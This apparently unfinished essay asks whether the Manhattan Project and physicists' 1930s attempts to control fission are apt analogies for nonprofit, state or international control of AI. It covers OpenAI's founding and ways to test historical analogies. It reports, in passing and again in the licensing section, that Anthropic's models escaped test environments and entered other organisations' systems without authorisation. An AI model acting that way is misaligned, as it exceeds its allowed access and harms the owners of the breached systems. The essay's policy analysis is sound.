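# Nonprofit and public control of AI: are the Manhattan Project and other historical cases apt analogies?

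## The question, and what it means to control a technology

People who debate the future of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether private companies, nonprofit organisations, national governments or an international body should control it. Many argue from history, most often from the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, drew the comparison before the company existed. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed the entrepreneur Elon Musk to ask whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange from the record of Musk's later lawsuit against Altman.

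Altman believed that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it seemed better for someone other than Google to develop it first. He proposed that the technology belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit", with start-up-like pay for the staff if the work succeeded. The project would comply with all regulation and push for it. He expected many of the top fifty or so researchers to join. Musk replied two hours later that the idea was probably worth a conversation. OpenAI launched as a nonprofit that December.

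Altman's proposal combined the scale and urgency of the Manhattan Project with nonprofit ownership, two things that had historically been separate. The Manhattan Project was a state weapons programme. The United States government paid for it, owned what it produced and decided how to use the bombs, and no nonprofit held the results in trust for the world. Nonprofit ownership comes from the tradition of foundations and research charities, which hold an asset for a stated purpose and have no army, tax revenue or secrecy law behind them. Musk, who put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, later accused Altman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), an advisory jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. Because the case was decided on a deadline,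 it left the argument about nonprofit ownership largely unchanged.

### Frontier AI and the companies that build it

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called model weights, which a developer's computers adjust repeatedly during training until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can copy them like any other file, and can run the model with enough computers. Training and running models takes compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Capabilities have grown with compute along fairly regular curves, which researchers call scaling laws. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that models could hardly program four years earlier and now produce most of the software written inside the leading AI companies.

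AI development may lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across nearly all intellectual tasks, or to superintelligence, which would far exceed the best people at nearly all of them. "Superintelligence" became ambiguous in official American usage in September 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence".

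At the end of 2026, a handful of private companies build frontier AI. Five American ones (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed a White House accord on AI safety on 29 September, together with Nvidia, which designs the chips that most of them depend on. Developers in China compete with them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes these models as getting closer to the best proprietary ones. Publication matters for control because nobody can recall weights once others have copied them.

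The question of who should control AI arises partly from its dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei lists loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption, and adds that commercial competition can make all of these worse. Some of these problems have already occurred. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

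The question also arises because so few people decide whether to release AI models. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic with the American president, who alone can order the launch of nuclear weapons. The harm from a model comes later, when someone misuses it, rather than within half an hour of a launch, but each company head is still one person whose decision to release a model could eventually hurt millions of people. Gibbons thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons is useful at least here, because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility.

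### Fission, fissile material and dual use

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus breaks into two lighter ones and releases energy and two or three neutrons, each of which can split another nucleus. A reactor holds this chain reaction steady and uses the heat to make electricity, while a bomb lets it multiply until the material blows itself apart. Fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb, is hard to obtain. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, so a bomb-maker has to concentrate it in large plants, and plutonium has to come from a reactor. Much of the same equipment therefore serves both power stations and weapons, which makes nuclear technology dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military or harmful applications.

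AI is dual-use as well. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that dual use was a common reason for the comparison. Several of them compare advanced chips to fissile material, as a scarce physical input that governments can try to restrict. But unlike nuclear weapons, AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that is used across most of the economy, as electricity is.

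### The powers that make up control

Control of a technology consists of several powers, and different parties can hold different ones through a charter, a contract or physical possession.

| Power | What its holder can do |
|---|---|
| Owning the asset | Keep, sell or license the weights, patents, plants or material |
| Appointing those in charge | Choose and dismiss directors, a chief executive or an agency head |
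| Directing the work | Decide what to build, and how fast |
| Vetoing a release | Stop a model, product or weapon from leaving the laboratory |
| Holding the physical inputs | Supply or cut off chips, data centres, electricity or uranium |
| Funding | Attach conditions to money, or withdraw it |
| Distributing the benefits | Settle who gets the profits, the access and the knowledge |

OpenAI's first two years, documented in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, show how different parties can hold these powers. In June 2015 Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and that five people, including Musk and himself, decide how to use it whenever "the good of the world" gave no obvious answer. Somebody else would run the team, probably without a seat among the five. In November Altman planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology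 that might compromise humanity's safety. Musk promised to cover whatever part of a $1 billion commitment other donors did not provide. In September 2016 Microsoft offered $60 million worth of compute for $10 million. Under these plans, a foundation would have owned the technology, a board could have blocked unsafe releases, and a manager would have directed the daily work, while a large company owned the machines and one donor provided much of the money.

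The power to withhold funding turned out to matter more than some of the others. In September 2017, during talks about a new corporate structure, the co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that the terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk replied the same afternoon that the discussions were over and that he would give OpenAI no more money until the two firmly committed to staying. He had this leverage without owning OpenAI, because a laboratory that cannot pay for its research has little use for its other powers. Costs were also rising. *The OpenAI trial offered clues but no verdict* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes a 2018 email in which Musk warned that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough.

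Altman's May 2015 email covered few of the items in the table. He proposed that the world would own the technology and, by implication, receive its benefits, and his promise to comply with regulation left room for a government veto. He had not yet worked out who would appoint the leaders, who would pay, or whose computers the project would use.

### Four forms of control

Proposals for AI mostly come down to four forms, which differ in who has the final say.

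Under **nonprofit control**, that final say belongs to an organisation that has no owners and is bound to a stated purpose. It may own the technology directly or control a company that makes it, as OpenAI's nonprofit came to do. Nobody can claim the organisation's surplus as a shareholder would, which removes one motive for ignoring the purpose but also means the organisation has to find money from sources other than shareholders.

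**State control** in its full form is state ownership, in which a government owns the facilities, the materials or the company. The government can still let a university or a private firm run them, an arrangement known as contractor operation. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that the state should own them because a weapon of mass destruction should not be left to oligarchs. Adam Thierer opposes this in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and points out that every major technological revolution has brought calls for central management or government ownership.

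Proposals for partial public stakes fall between these positions. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed public wealth fund to which OpenAI would donate shares, and reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go further. Altman has reportedly suggested giving American sovereign funds a five per cent stake in each leading AI company (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). A stake of that size would give the public a share of the profits but would not by itself let the government choose the directors or stop a release, so it is more a way of distributing benefits than a form of state control.

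**International control** can mean international ownership, in which a body created by several states owns and runs the dangerous part of a technology. American officials proposed this for atomic energy in 1946. The term can also mean international inspection, in which states and companies keep their plants and an international agency inspects them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this through safeguards, which use accounting and inspection to check whether anyone is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Discussions of AI often use the same term for both, although an inspector holds hardly any of the powers in the table.

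Under the last form, **private control under regulation**, companies keep ownership and control appointments, funding and daily direction, while a government sets conditions and may hold a veto over releases. Amodei, who as head of Anthropic has an interest in a system that lets the company continue to exist, argues for a version of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposes legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and the overall pace of development. He regards a halt to AI development as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

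The strength of this last form of control depends on whether anyone outside the company can enforce the conditions. The White House accord of September 2026 asks for four layers of checks: internal controls on each model, a separate internal team to test them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. It creates no legal requirements. Trump described it as "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves, so under the accord they keep the veto. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a related objection to Amodei's evaluators. Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, but those supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects that evaluators without that backing will either end up working for the industry or be outmatched by it.

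### Who uses the Manhattan Project comparison

American officials and advisers use the Manhattan Project comparison mainly to call for speed. A congressional commission recommended a programme on that model in 2024, and in February 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons, who collects these examples, finds that people who want restraint also look to nuclear history, but usually to the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and the IAEA, which both came later. Journalists and commentators like to compare AI developers with J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos.

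Many people at the leading AI companies believe that superintelligence could destroy civilisation, yet they keep building towards it. To explain why, the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita searched Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb for the reasons its makers had for building it (*Why would anyone build it?*, 2026). He found several that AI developers now repeat, including that such discoveries are inevitable, so refusing to take part changes nothing, and that the enemy will build the technology if we do not. Altman gives both reasons within a few lines of his 2015 email, with Google rather than Germany as the rival.

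Scholars have used the nuclear past for a wider range of purposes. Hatz sorts the 43 works into four groups by subject: the early years of a transformative technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Many of them borrow concepts such as deterrence, identify mistakes to avoid, or cite the radical plans of the 1940s to show that serious people once considered such ideas, without proposing to copy a nuclear institution. Other scholars reject the comparison outright, including the historian Adam Tooze in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not the New "Manhattan Project"* (2026). The two camps may not always mean the same thing by "Manhattan Project", which can refer to a crash programme, a weapon, an arms race, or the later system of treaties and inspectors.

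## How to test a historical analogy

People who cite the Manhattan Project in debates about AI are arguing from analogy. When people argue this way, they take two things known to be alike in some respects and infer that a further feature of one probably belongs to the other too. In 1785, for example, the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He concluded that they might also support life. John Stuart Mill later objected that people knew too little about the planets for these similarities to count for much.

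The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) separates analogical arguments that make a conclusion more probable from those that only make it worth investigating. Someone who says "governments once took international ownership seriously, so we should at least consider it for AI" needs much less historical support than someone who says it would work.

### Why causes matter more than likenesses

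Counting the likenesses and subtracting the differences is an unreliable way to judge an analogy, because many of them have no bearing on the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein illustrated this with swans and line segments. "Has the same colour as" follows the same logical rules among swans as "is congruent with" does among line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but we can't infer from this that congruent line segments do too.

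Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed in 1966 that the known likenesses must be causally connected to the feature that the argument carries over, and that the two things must not differ in any essential respect. Physicists had built a theory of heat conduction on an analogy with flowing fluid. For Hesse, that analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to the theory of fluid flow. (Hesse also required observable likenesses, which would rule out every analogy in mathematics.)

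Even the causal requirement may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory. He guessed that metal points would attract lightning as they attracted electricity, although he knew of no cause linking this property to the other twelve. But Franklin could propose an experiment to test his guess. We can't repeat the 1940s as an experiment, so a historical argument depends more on a good explanation of why events turned out as they did.

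In the psychologist Dedre Gentner's 1983 theory of analogy, shared relations between things matter much more than shared features of each thing alone. A famous director is a feature that an AI laboratory might share with Los Alamos. If fear of a rival also makes its staff work faster, that is a shared relation and counts for more, especially when it is part of a connected system of shared relations.

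A close structural match can still mislead. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that Mars might support simple life. Present-day Mars is colder than ancient Mars, so it matches Antarctica more closely. But cold hinders life, so the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago is the better candidate.

Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, therefore starts with the source case, where the known similarities must be clearly connected to the further feature. There must also be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference to prevent it. English law has a good example. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The manufacturer could foresee that carelessness would cause harm, and the consumer had no chance to examine the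 contents first. Judges later applied the same principle to a firm whose negligent repair made a lift collapse, but not when a defective crane injured a workman who could have examined it and knew about the defects. Although a crane is more like a lift than ginger beer is, the reason for the original decision was missing in the crane case.

Another philosopher, John Norton, doubts that any general rule can establish that an analogy is sound, because each analogy depends on particular facts about its subject. Bartha's two conditions can still serve as a guide to which facts to look for.

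### How leaders choose their analogies

Political leaders rarely choose analogies this carefully. While deciding whether to send large forces to Vietnam, President Lyndon Johnson wrote himself a note that read "To give in = another Munich," referring to the 1938 agreement in which Britain accepted Hitler's demand for part of Czechoslovakia. Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend, repeatedly warned him that Vietnam was different. The political scientist Khong Yuen Foong tells this story in an essay, *Beware of Munich* (2021), and argues that such comparisons mislead because they highlight similarities and obscure crucial differences. Khong's book on the analogies behind the Vietnam decisions found that decision makers pick an analogy for its "superficial similarities" to the situation before them. Hornstein (2021), in *Afghanistanization*, applies this finding to the Obama administration's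 comparison of Afghanistan with Vietnam.

Laboratory evidence also supports this, though less firmly. According to Gentner's *Analogy* (2025), people in experiments in the 1980s and 1990s tended to recall past cases by their surface features, and often failed to recall a better match they had in memory. Other researchers later disputed these findings.

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May advised officials to first sort what they believe about a situation into what they know, what is unclear and what they presume. When someone brings up a historical parallel, officials should write down the likenesses and the differences. May recommended further discussion unless they could find at least three of each. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) recounts the book's best example, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's advisers compared a surprise air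 strike on Cuba with the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, which helped persuade Kennedy against the strike, and they dropped less useful parallels with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade. Listing differences helps people notice them, but to judge which ones matter, people also need to examine causes, as Hesse and Bartha do.

### The four questions

Putting the two approaches together gives a test for any historical case that people cite in the argument over who should control AI:

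1. Is the description of the source case correct?
2. Which feature of the case produced its outcome?
3. Does AI have that feature?
4. Does any difference between the case and AI break the link between the feature and the outcome?

The Munich analogy has trouble with the second question even before anyone applies it to a new crisis, because its lesson assumes that a firmer Britain would have stopped Hitler and prevented the Second World War. As Khong points out, nobody has proved this. The last two questions can have different answers, because AI may share the important feature while something else stops that feature from having the same effect. An argument that fails the test may still have a true conclusion, but that conclusion needs other support.

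### A worked example: licences for nuclear power plants

A common argument in AI policy runs: nuclear power plants need a licence from a strict regulator, so frontier AI should too.

**Is the description correct?** It is broadly correct. In the United States, a company cannot run a commercial nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency. But the licence is only one part of a larger system, which Hatz describes in a review of research on the comparison. Operators must show that certain risks stay below thresholds set in advance, an approach known as affirmative safety. Liability laws often direct claims after an accident to the operator, limit the total, and require insurance or a government indemnity. Operators also report incidents so the whole industry can learn from them.

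**Which feature produced the outcome?** To say that nuclear plants need a licence is to state what the law requires, but the argument also depends on licensing making plants safer. If it does, the most likely reason is that operators carry the burden of proof. Before a reactor starts, they must satisfy independent experts who can refuse approval. This depends on engineers being able to estimate how a reactor might fail and what would follow. It is impossible to tell from one industry how much of its safety comes from the regulator and how much from the engineering. Some of the research that Hatz reviews also looks at aviation and pharmaceuticals, where regulators also approve products before use, and this makes it more plausible that prior approval itself helps. Someone who thinks strict rules made nuclear power needlessly expensive would accept all of this and still not want to copy nuclear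 licensing.

**Does AI have that feature?** AI has it only in part. Few companies build frontier AI, so a regulator could easily identify them and demand proof of safety, but they would struggle to provide it. The works in Hatz's review mention that models are "black boxes" whose inner workings are hard to inspect, that safety goals for AI may be ambiguous, and that much of the relevant information is sensitive. Models can also develop capabilities nobody predicted, and users find new ways to misuse them. A reactor, by contrast, does one job, and its designers know most of the ways it can go wrong.

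**Does any difference break the link?** Two differences weaken it. First, a reactor stays where its owner built it and a regulator can order it to shut down, but a licence has little effect on copies of model weights that someone has stolen or published. Second, a reactor harms nobody while it is still a design, but a model can do damage during testing, as Anthropic's models did when they entered other organisations' systems. A licence that applied only at release would come too late, which is one reason several authors want oversight to cover development and testing as well.

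The nuclear case therefore supports a narrower proposal than the original, that developers should have to convince an outside expert body with the power to refuse before they train or release a frontier model. It gives little reason to expect as much assurance as reactors have, at least until people can measure the risks of AI much better. It also concerns only the veto, which is one of the powers that make up control. A licensed power company still owns its plant and appoints its managers, so the example favours private control under regulation and provides little evidence for or against public ownership.

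### What researchers have taken from nuclear history

Hatz found the 43 works by searching academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports that combined AI with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", then checking their reference lists. Each work had to focus on AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain, which Hatz defines broadly enough to include Cold War arms races and treaties. Hatz excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, that made no recommendations for AI, or that argued only for extending existing agreements to cover particular uses such as AI weapons.

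Authors in each of Hatz's four groups draw different lessons:

| Problem area | Examples of what authors conclude |
|---|---|
| Early development of a transformative technology | Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, so AI developers should not count on secrecy to buy time for safety work at the end (Ord). A crisis can briefly make radical proposals politically possible (Zaidi and Dafoe). |
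| Security and strategy | Spending on safety can increase the risk of a race if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner (Stafford and colleagues). States might deter each other from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the infrastructure it needs (Hendrycks and colleagues). |
| International institutions and agreements | The IAEA is a frequent model, but most authors doubt that anyone could copy it directly. Verifying an AI treaty might be manageable if inspectors concentrate on chips (Baker). |
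| Domestic safety regulation | Developers should prove safety in advance, report incidents and answer to a single external body with a clear mandate (several authors). |

People who compare AI to nuclear technology justify the comparison by pointing out that both came from scientific breakthroughs, have great strategic importance and could transform society. Many also argue that nuclear weapons are the best precedent for a technology that could cause a global catastrophe. They just as consistently note that AI is software, that it is advancing faster, that private companies lead its development, and that inspectors would find it much harder to monitor. Governments also lack the shared view of AI's dangers that they had of nuclear dangers after Hiroshima.

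Earlier works often focused on the 1940s, while more recent ones tend to focus on later treaties, inspections and safety regulation. Hatz suspects the most relevant part of nuclear history may change faster than researchers can publish.

### Whether AI and nuclear technology differ too much

Several critics think AI differs too much from nuclear weapons for the analogy to be useful. Hatz cites Kaushik, Klyman and Piliero, and Sepasspour for the objection that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is a general-purpose technology. Stewart stresses that AI is digital and hard to detect. Others point out that companies play a large role in AI, that people disagree about how dangerous it is, and that its future development is uncertain.

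Hatz replies that even if AI does not closely resemble nuclear technology, scholars can draw on nuclear history for concepts, warnings and precedents for bold proposals, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. A borrowed concept can help scholars identify precisely where AI differs, and learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is a useful warning.

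This reply works best for concepts and bold proposals. A concept only has to fit AI after someone has adapted it, and a precedent for boldness only has to show that an idea is worth considering. A warning has to pass the same test as a prediction of success, because it claims that the two cases share a cause. If a plan failed in 1946 because one side saw it as a way to preserve the other's lead, that failure is a reason to doubt an AI plan only if rivals would see the AI plan the same way. The review's selection rules also favour Hatz's conclusion, since a critic who dismissed the comparison briefly and recommended nothing would not have been among the 43.

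A difference between AI and a historical case weakens only the comparisons that depend on it, so the critics go too far when they treat any large difference as ruling out every comparison. AI's many civilian uses are a strong argument against a ban modelled on weapons treaties, but they don't affect whether spies can steal secrets from a closely guarded laboratory. Similarly, any plan that relies on counting and guarding material is weaker because AI is software, which barely affects a proposal to make developers pay for the accidents they cause.

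### Nuclear weapons among other metaphors for AI

The four questions test an analogy someone has already chosen, but they don't explain why that person chose nuclear weapons rather than, say, electricity. *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas's survey for the Institute for Law & AI, collects 55 analogies for AI and groups them by what they describe: what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is for, and what side effects it has. Each analogy draws policymakers' attention to different problems. Comparing AI with nuclear weapons emphasises geopolitics, races between states and proliferation. Comparing it with electricity emphasises how widely useful it is and how its benefits are distributed. Treating AI as a product makes ordinary product safety law seem to fit, although that law may miss dangers that arise during development.

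Maas reports a 2011 experiment in which researchers described crime as a "beast" to some participants and as a "virus" to others. The first group was more likely to recommend policing and punishment, but most of the second group did too. A metaphor can therefore influence opinions without determining them. Maas thinks the effect can last longer in law, where a poor analogy may become entrenched and produce ineffective or even dangerous rules. Proposals for new institutions also imply comparisons. Calling for a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory, suggests that the main task is joint research.

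The nuclear comparison favours certain answers about who should control AI by making governments look like the natural owners and secrecy look normal. Someone who started from medicine or the internet would probably think first of companies, charities or standards bodies.

### Learning from one famous case

Even a sound analogy is limited if it depends on a single event. The political scientist Alexander George thought it dangerous to draw lessons from one case, partly because experts often disagree about what the lesson is (George (1999), in *Knowledge for Statecraft*). Neustadt and May had warned against relying on one analogy, but in George's view they had not explained how to learn from many. His method is to ask the same questions about several cases of the same kind, such as attempts at deterrence, and look for the conditions under which they succeed or fail.

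That is hard to do with the atomic bomb, which was invented only once. Zaidi and Dafoe, who wrote one of the studies in Hatz's review, acknowledge this problem and add that the historical record may be biased. Ord notes that history does not show what would have happened if people had chosen differently.

Relying on famous cases makes matters worse. The Manhattan Project is well known largely because it produced a working bomb, and crash programmes that produced nothing attract far fewer comparisons. Someone who studies only the success could easily conclude that money, urgency and central direction are enough to solve a hard technical problem, because they don't see the failures that had all three. Less famous cases help correct this, particularly those where a different kind of owner faced a similar problem, or the same kind of owner got a different result.

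## Physicists' attempts to control fission themselves, 1934–1940

Before any government ran an atomic bomb programme, a few physicists tried to control fission themselves, using patents, a private research fund and an agreement not to publish. These attempts are the closest that nuclear history comes to control by a nonprofit or by the researchers. Most of them began with Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who left Germany soon after Hitler came to power in 1933.

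### Szilard's secret patent

In London that September, Szilard realised that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. He had recently read an H. G. Wells novel in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, so when he applied for a British patent in the spring of 1934, he wanted to keep it secret. According to Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), an inventor could do this only by assigning the patent to the government. The War Office turned him down in October 1935, but the Admiralty accepted the patent in February 1936 (Nuclear Weapon Archive).

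The archive also calls Szilard the legally recognised inventor of the atomic bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein analysed the patent on the blog Restricted Data and found neither a bomb nor a workable reactor in it. Nobody had discovered fission yet, so Szilard knew of no element that would behave as he needed. He relied partly on "dineutrons", pairs of neutrons stuck together, which nobody had observed. Wellerstein thinks it would have been reasonable for an official to ignore the patent in 1935.

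Szilard said he assigned the patent to keep it secret. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein suggests that Szilard mainly wanted military officials to notice the idea and pay for research, which they did not do. Leading British physicists suspected that he was after money. In December 1938, after finding no suitable element, Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later he learned that chemists in Berlin had split uranium, and he cabled to reinstate the patent.

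### A private fund for fission research

Money was a problem from the start. In the mid-1930s Szilard wanted £2,000 to test the elements one by one, and the chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann tried and failed to raise it. In 1938 the financier Lewis Strauss considered setting up a tax-free foundation that would make radioactive elements for medicine and hold patents by Szilard and a colleague. After the discovery of fission, Szilard and some friends set up a smaller body, the Association for Scientific Collaboration, to receive and spend money for experiments.

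An inventor lent Szilard $2,000, which he used to rent a gram of radium for a neutron source. On 3 March 1939, he and Walter Zinn used the source at Columbia University to show that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Private money later paid for more radium, part of Zinn's leave from his teaching job and a chemist's wages. Szilard still owed money to the friends who had lent it, and the next step required tons of graphite.

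In October 1939 Szilard asked the Union Carbon and Carbide Company to lend him about $2,000 worth of graphite. Its research director replied that Szilard was asking him to gamble with the stockholders' money. Szilard then hoped to get the government's blessing and use it to raise funds from foundations. Instead, a new federal Uranium Committee promised $6,000, which arrived only in the spring of 1940. Szilard recalled that for most of the year before the money came, nobody in the United States ran a single experiment aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium.

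Once the government was funding the research, it also decided whose advice to take. In June 1940 the committee's chairman dissolved a technical group that included Szilard and Enrico Fermi, the Italian physicist who led the Columbia experiments. He feared that if the work failed, Congress would ask why officials had spent so much on the advice of people who were not long-standing citizens. By November, Szilard was a Columbia employee working on a $40,000 government contract. His association had shown that private donors could pay for a small experiment, but it never had enough money to direct the research that followed.

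### The French patents

A public body owned the leading French team's inventions. In the first days of May 1939, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski of the Collège de France in Paris filed three patents on behalf of the Caisse nationale de la recherche scientifique, the national research fund (Pierre Radvanyi, Europhysics News, 2009). Two covered reactors, including the use of neutron-absorbing rods to control the reaction, and the third covered bombs.

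Joliot-Curie also negotiated with Union Minière, the Belgian company that owned the most important uranium mines, and it supplied eight tons of uranium oxide. In March 1940 the French armaments minister sent a secret mission to Norway for heavy water, which the team needed to slow neutrons down. France therefore had patents, uranium and heavy water under something close to a single public plan until Germany invaded in May. Halban and Kowarski escaped to England with the heavy water.

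The patents did not give France control of the technology abroad. In 1942 Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American atomic research, worried that granting them would publicise the idea of a reactor and give foreigners a claim on it. To prevent this, the American patent commissioner declared the two reactor applications secret, which stopped their progress, according to Restricted Data's *This Week in Nuclear History*. In 1959 an American court rejected them because they did not explain well enough how to build a reactor. Wellerstein considers this somewhat unfair to a document written twenty years earlier. He adds that even if the French had won, the American government could probably have used the invention on its own terms and paid them royalties.

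The patents did have some diplomatic value. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, complained in a memoir that France had gained bargaining power far beyond what the patents justified (quoted in Isegoria's *France acquired a bargaining power out of all proportion* (2025)).

### Why the Paris team published

A patent could not keep a discovery secret once other laboratories had made it, so Szilard also tried to persuade physicists not to publish. In 1935 he suggested sharing dangerous results only with nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. The discovery of fission made this urgent. A chain reaction was possible only if each splitting nucleus released more than one neutron on average, and nobody yet knew the number. When Szilard proposed secrecy, Fermi answered "Nuts!" and put the chance of a chain reaction at about ten per cent. Their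 colleague Isidor Rabi objected that ten per cent was not a remote possibility if they might die of it.

Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) reconstructs what happened next from the physicists' letters and from interviews. On 2 February 1939 Szilard warned Joliot-Curie by letter that he might later send a cable proposing to withhold results. No cable followed for weeks, and on 18 March the Paris team reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing but had asked *Physical Review* to delay publishing their papers.

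On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré working with Szilard, cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would submit papers as usual, so the date of receipt would prove who had made a discovery first, but journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

Most of the people they approached agreed. Fermi accepted the majority's wish, and a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to hold back future papers. Two prominent British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, supported the plan. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who was visiting the United States, also supported it, although he doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that physicists could keep it secret.

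Joliot-Curie refused on 7 April. He believed in open science, and he and his colleagues had several practical objections as well:

- They doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented agreement which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group.
- If someone else published first, they might struggle to raise money for nuclear power, which they thought much closer than a bomb.
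- Papers sent by post to four countries would probably reach German and Soviet scientists anyway.
- An American news service had wrongly reported that the Carnegie group had already announced the Paris result.

Kowarski went further and suspected that the proposal was meant to make the French lose their lead, according to Delime (2022), a French thesis on the team. Fermi had unintentionally encouraged such doubts two days after Szilard's first letter, when he wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission work without mentioning secrecy.

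Columbia then released its papers. Szilard recalled that the decision was partly due to a misunderstanding. He had told a physicist in Illinois the results in confidence, and when Rabi found that the physicist knew them, Rabi concluded that they were no longer secret. On 22 April the Paris team published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany who read it alerted their governments, and official research followed.

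Only the Paris and Columbia groups were running this kind of experiment in early 1939, but the plan still failed because one of them had good reasons to publish, little reason to trust the other, and nothing to gain by waiting. Szilard later suggested paying young physicists who held back papers, but he had no money to offer in 1939.

### How withholding became general in 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but their American colleagues largely continued. Szilard held back his own paper on how to build a reactor. He also persuaded a graduate student to withhold a thesis, and Louis Turner, a Princeton physicist, to delay a paper on what turned out to be the way to produce plutonium. When Szilard asked the Uranium Committee for help in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

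In June two Berkeley physicists published the first step of the process that Turner had predicted, without seeing its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had just become chairman of a subcommittee on uranium publications at the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences. He wrote to journal editors proposing that they send him fission papers before printing them. His committee circulated the papers by post, released the harmless ones and withheld the rest. The withheld papers would eventually be published with their original dates, and their authors would be credited for their public spirit.

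The editors agreed, and within weeks the committee controlled everything American physicists published on fission. Like Weisskopf's earlier plan, this one protected authors' claims to their discoveries. Breit had a standing that Szilard lacked, but the bigger change was that France was collapsing. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier, but that American scientists were now "essentially on a war basis".

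Soviet physicists inferred that the United States had a nuclear programme when the names of prominent scientists disappeared from the journals.

### Did a withheld measurement mislead Germany?

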